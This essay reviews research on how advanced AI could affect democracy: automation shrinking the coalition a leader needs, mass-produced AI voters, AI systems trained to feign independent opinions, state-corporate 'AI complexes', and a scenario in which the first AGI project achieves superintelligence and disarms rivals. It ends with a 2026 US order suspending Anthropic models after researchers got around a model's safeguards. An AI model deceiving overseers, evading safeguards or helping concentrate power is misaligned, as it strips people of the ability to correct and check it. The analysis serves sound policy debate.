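Economic growth could also change the result. Gifts are worth more to each supporter than the barrier when the number of supporters is below the budget divided by the barrier's benefit to each person. If the budget grew a hundredfold, to 10,000, but the best public good it could buy was worth only 20 to each person, that threshold would rise from 100 supporters to 500. Goldstein and Salib cite recent work arguing that public goods will matter even more in the future, which would limit the rise.

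### Ten people with the passwords

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why far-future conditions would weaken a democratic leader's incentive to provide public goods. But the theory takes as given the number of supporters a leader needs. A constitution can require a leader to win 501 votes, but that requirement has force only if other people will remove a leader who loses and refuses to go.

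Suppose she would need the help of 200 soldiers, clerks and engineers to ignore the election. Even if she gave them the whole budget, each would get 0.5, less than the flood barrier is worth to them. Now suppose machines do their jobs, and ten people hold the passwords. She can offer each of these people 10. The theory that explains why elected leaders build flood barriers also predicts that these ten would help her cancel the election.

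The country could again raise the number of people the leader must win over by dividing up control of the machines. If an order to the automated police needed majorities in five separate bodies of 101 members each, she would need 255 supporters, and her gifts would fall to about 0.4 each. But the machines themselves would have to enforce this rule, because if a dozen engineers could install an update that skipped the check, she would only need to win over those engineers.

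Goldstein and Salib rely on regular elections, the separation of powers and individual rights to stop anyone from becoming so dominant. These have often worked, but mostly because judges, officers and officials could refuse an order. An automated state would have to deliberately give some people that ability.

### Voting out a mistake

Voters often know little about policy, but the error-correction argument only requires them to notice that things are going badly and vote for someone else. Goldstein and Salib think this ability will be more valuable in the far future, when nobody can be sure which policies will work and a bad one could last much longer.

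Voters can correct a government's mistake only if it is still reversible on election day. An economy that grows by 3 percent a year is about 13 percent larger after a four-year term. If it doubled every year, as some forecasts of full automation allow, it would be 16 times as large. If a government gave away control of the first robot factories at the start of its term, those factories could have built most of the economy by the next election. Shorter terms would help, as would laws that expire unless the legislature renews them.

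Goldstein and Salib compare keeping markets and democracy with skipping elections and putting good people in charge. In their example, a small group that seizes power has a 20 percent chance of producing a future half as good as the best possible one, so this plan achieves 10 percent of the best on average. Keeping markets and democracy achieves 45 percent, but they assume it is certain to succeed, which is the point in dispute. If democracy might instead collapse into a worthless future, the two plans are equal when its chance of survival is about 22 percent. Keeping democracy is therefore better even under quite pessimistic assumptions about its survival, though the figures are invented.

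Goldstein and Salib also question the "long reflection", the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill's proposal that humanity should work out what it values, perhaps over centuries, before doing anything irreversible. At 3 percent growth, the economy would become more than 360 times larger in 200 years. A society that wanted to reflect before it changed would therefore have to block even ordinary growth, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that it could do so while remaining liberal.

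Elections also let people with different values live together, because the losers expect to win later. Suppose holding power is worth 10 to each of two parties, losing is worth nothing, and fighting a civil war is worth 4 on average. A party that expects to win half of all elections gets 5 on average and accepts defeat. If its chance falls to one in ten, it gets 1 and would rather fight. Goldstein and Salib expect compromise to matter more when citizens include enhanced humans and many kinds of AI. But giving AI systems the vote could reduce one side's chance of ever winning to almost nothing.

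### One agent, one vote

Markets can handle large differences in how much each participant does. One trader with an algorithm can already direct millions of transactions a day, and if the algorithm breaks the law, the courts can punish the trader. Elections, by contrast, count every voter equally, which is tolerable among humans because raising a child takes many years and parents have little control over how their children will vote.

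Suppose 100 million people vote in an election, and running an AI voter for the day costs $5. For $505 million, a rich person could create 101 million voters who all agree with him and outvote everyone else. In selectorate theory's terms, the leader would then need only one supporter. Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies.

One option is to exclude any AI that follows a particular person's instructions, because its vote would duplicate that person's. This is sensible for AI assistants, but officials would have to distinguish an AI with its own opinions from one trained to pretend to have them. The AI's owner would have good reason to hide the difference.

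Another option is to cap the AIs' share of the total. With a cap of 20 percent, all AI votes together would count as 25 million against 100 million human votes, no matter how many AIs there were. A candidate backed by all the AIs could still win with just over 37.5 percent of the human vote. The cap would not stop the race to make copies either, because a company that ran nine-tenths of the AI voters would control 22.5 million votes.

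The law could therefore limit the copying of AIs, or require that new AIs differ at random in their political views. A company that ran 10 million such voters could not count on their support. Inspectors would need access to every large data centre to check that the variation was random. Goldstein and Salib also mention installing basic liberal values in every new AI, which would give great influence to whoever chose those values.

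Many of these rules would have to be in the constitution, since an ordinary majority could otherwise repeal them. Goldstein and Salib argue that all parties should prefer such rules if buying votes is expensive and nobody knows who would win the race. A company that already expected to win would not have this reason to support them, so a country would do better to adopt them early. Goldstein and Salib leave open which remedy is best, partly because it depends on whether AIs have wellbeing. If AIs do, a permanent cap might be unjust to them, but removing it could leave people with almost no say.

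### The narrow corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson, who modelled democracy as a bargain made under threat of revolt, later argued that free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Surveillance could create a "despotic Leviathan", a state that nobody can restrain. If private groups gained powerful AI faster than the state did, they could leave an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern.

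Automating officials' decisions could contribute to the first danger. Suppose 100 housing officers decide whether tenants who missed a deadline should lose their benefits. Some officers are lenient, some are harsh, and a few might refuse an order to punish a town that voted for the opposition. An AI system would treat everyone consistently and not take bribes. But the power to be lenient would pass to whoever wrote its instructions, and a minister could punish the town by changing one line of those instructions.

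But better AI does not automatically make a state more capable. Bullock and colleagues describe a trial in which a tax department used a model to find fraudulent firms. Even after inspectors confirmed that firms the model had flagged did not exist, the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

To stay in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend technical safeguards, new forms of public participation, and agencies in which people keep meaningful oversight of AI. That oversight would help only if people had time to understand a decision and the power to stop it. An official who had to approve 10,000 decisions in an eight-hour day would have less than three seconds for each.

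Some evidence suggests that surveillance already helps governments control unrest. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China responded to protests by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduced unrest.

### Companies that a government cannot do without

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a worst case in which the state and the largest AI companies merge into an "AI complex". A government worried about China and slow growth exempts the companies from rules on land, energy and data. It then helps to finance them and guards their secrets, and the companies use their cheap capital to buy suppliers and customers. No one has to plan this outcome, because each step looks reasonable at the time.

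Companies outside the complex would come to depend on it. Suppose an insurer replaces staff who cost $60 million a year with AI that costs $10 million. Once the staff have gone, the AI company can raise its price to almost $60 million before rehiring becomes worthwhile, unless a rival undercuts it. A government that had automated its tax office would have the same problem, and would find it awkward to investigate its supplier.

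Goldstein and Salib are less worried about monopoly. Standard Oil and U.S. Steel once dominated their industries, but neither dominates world markets today. An owner who hoards a resource gives others a reason to invent a substitute, and a democracy can break up a company that grows too powerful, as the United States did with Standard Oil. Goldstein and Salib would apply the same approach in space, letting people claim and trade resources.

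Competition has a good record, but Standard Oil's rivals could hire their own engineers, while a company that wants to challenge the leading AI developer may need AI as good as the developer's. The government that broke up Standard Oil also had soldiers and clerks who did not work for the company.

Rather than slow AI down, Carvalho would again use competition policy to keep companies from gaining political power, which was part of the reason the United States passed its first federal antitrust law in 1890. Regulators now mostly look at prices and at market shares within each industry. If ten industries have five equal firms each, they look equally competitive by the usual measure whether they contain 50 separate companies or the same five in all ten. Carvalho would have regulators also consider how much of the whole economy one person or organisation controls.

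He also proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot. A company could not spend years cultivating them in advance, because nobody would know who they would be, though it could still try to bribe them once they were chosen. He argues that other advanced countries should develop their own AI so that they do not depend on American suppliers.

Carvalho accepts that cheap AI, available to everyone, would make an AI complex less likely. But he thinks democracy could still break down, because the rich would no longer need other people's work. In his example, a family that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which grow the family's food and clean its house. The family sells nothing and pays no wages, so taxes on sales, profits and wages raise nothing. A government could tax the land and the robots instead, as long as it could still make the family pay.

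### The first AGI project

Goldstein and Salib doubt that any single institution will come to dominate the world. They point out that none has ever done so, and they see no obvious path to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note that the research organisation describes as work in progress, outlines such a path:

1. The first project to build AGI decides whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board.
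2. The AGI improves itself or its successors so quickly that the project soon has superintelligence and nobody else does.
3. The project uses it to automate the economy, build an army, disarm other countries and stop rivals from catching up.

At that point the board would be a world government, whether or not anyone had meant to create one.

The argument depends heavily on the second step. With a six-month lead, the leader's AI would be about 1.4 times as powerful as its nearest rival's if AI doubles in power every year, and 64 times as powerful if it doubles every month. Forethought does not claim to know how fast progress would be or how long it would last. Rivals might also threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips. Goldstein and Salib's historical point is weak evidence against a version with rapid progress, because no past ruler had such a technology.

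Forethought thinks a company is the least likely kind of project to become a world government, because the government of its home country has far more force and can take it over. If there is a serious possibility of a project becoming a world government, Forethought would prefer one led by a coalition of democratic governments, since several governments could then object if one became authoritarian. This seems safer than giving one president control, but it would also remove a check, because the coalition would own the AI and command the police who might otherwise restrain its owner.

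The coalition would start under an interim agreement, as the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and renegotiate it after a fixed number of years. The members would be in a strong position to refuse. If the project already had a decisive military advantage by then, a treaty deadline would not be enough to make them share it.

Forethought would give each member country a fixed share of the votes, based roughly on its size. With one vote per person, a country could take control by creating millions of digital citizens. But fixed shares can become unfair. Suppose one country has 60 million people and 60 percent of the votes, and another has 40 million people and 40 percent of the votes. If the smaller country grows to 400 million while the other stays the same size, it will have 87 percent of the people but still 40 percent of the votes. Forethought acknowledges this tension but does not resolve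 it.

### The order of June 12

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could still stop an AI company. On June 2 the president signed an executive order on advanced AI that explicitly barred mandatory licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). A week later Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On June 12 the government ordered it by letter to cut off access to them for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disagreed with the order but obeyed it, turning both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check its users' nationality.

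Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

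The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new safeguard that blocked the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI, meanwhile, was asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

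The episode supports Forethought's view that a company is unlikely to overpower its own government, at least for now. It only partly fits Carvalho's forecast. He expected governments to remove obstacles to AI development, and this government created a large one overnight. But the promises that followed brought the company and the state closer together, as he also expected.

Anthropic was easy for the government to command because its managers, offices and bank accounts were within reach of American courts and police, and it had no robots to guard its data centres. Fable 5 was also only three days old, and Anthropic's older models stayed on. If hospitals, power stations and the tax office had depended on Fable 5, the government could not have switched it off without harming itself.

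The order worked because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, the numbers that let others run their own copies. A government cannot recall those copies by sending the developer a letter. It can still put controls on other points in the supply chain, but that takes more than a letter to one company willing to comply.

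A state can be powerful even if voters and courts do not control it. Export rules had not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and Rozenshtein doubts that such use is an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also suggests that the export rules fit this case poorly. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the letter imposed the kind of advance approval that the June 2 order had ruled out. The government was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Without published standards, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the letter was a punishment.

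Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that by October the administration had still not published its framework for advanced models. Voters cannot easily correct mistakes in rules they are not allowed to read. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set clear standards and a proper procedure, and Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe models under such a law. A company could then challenge a bad order in court, but the ruling would protect it only while the officials who control the machines obey judges.
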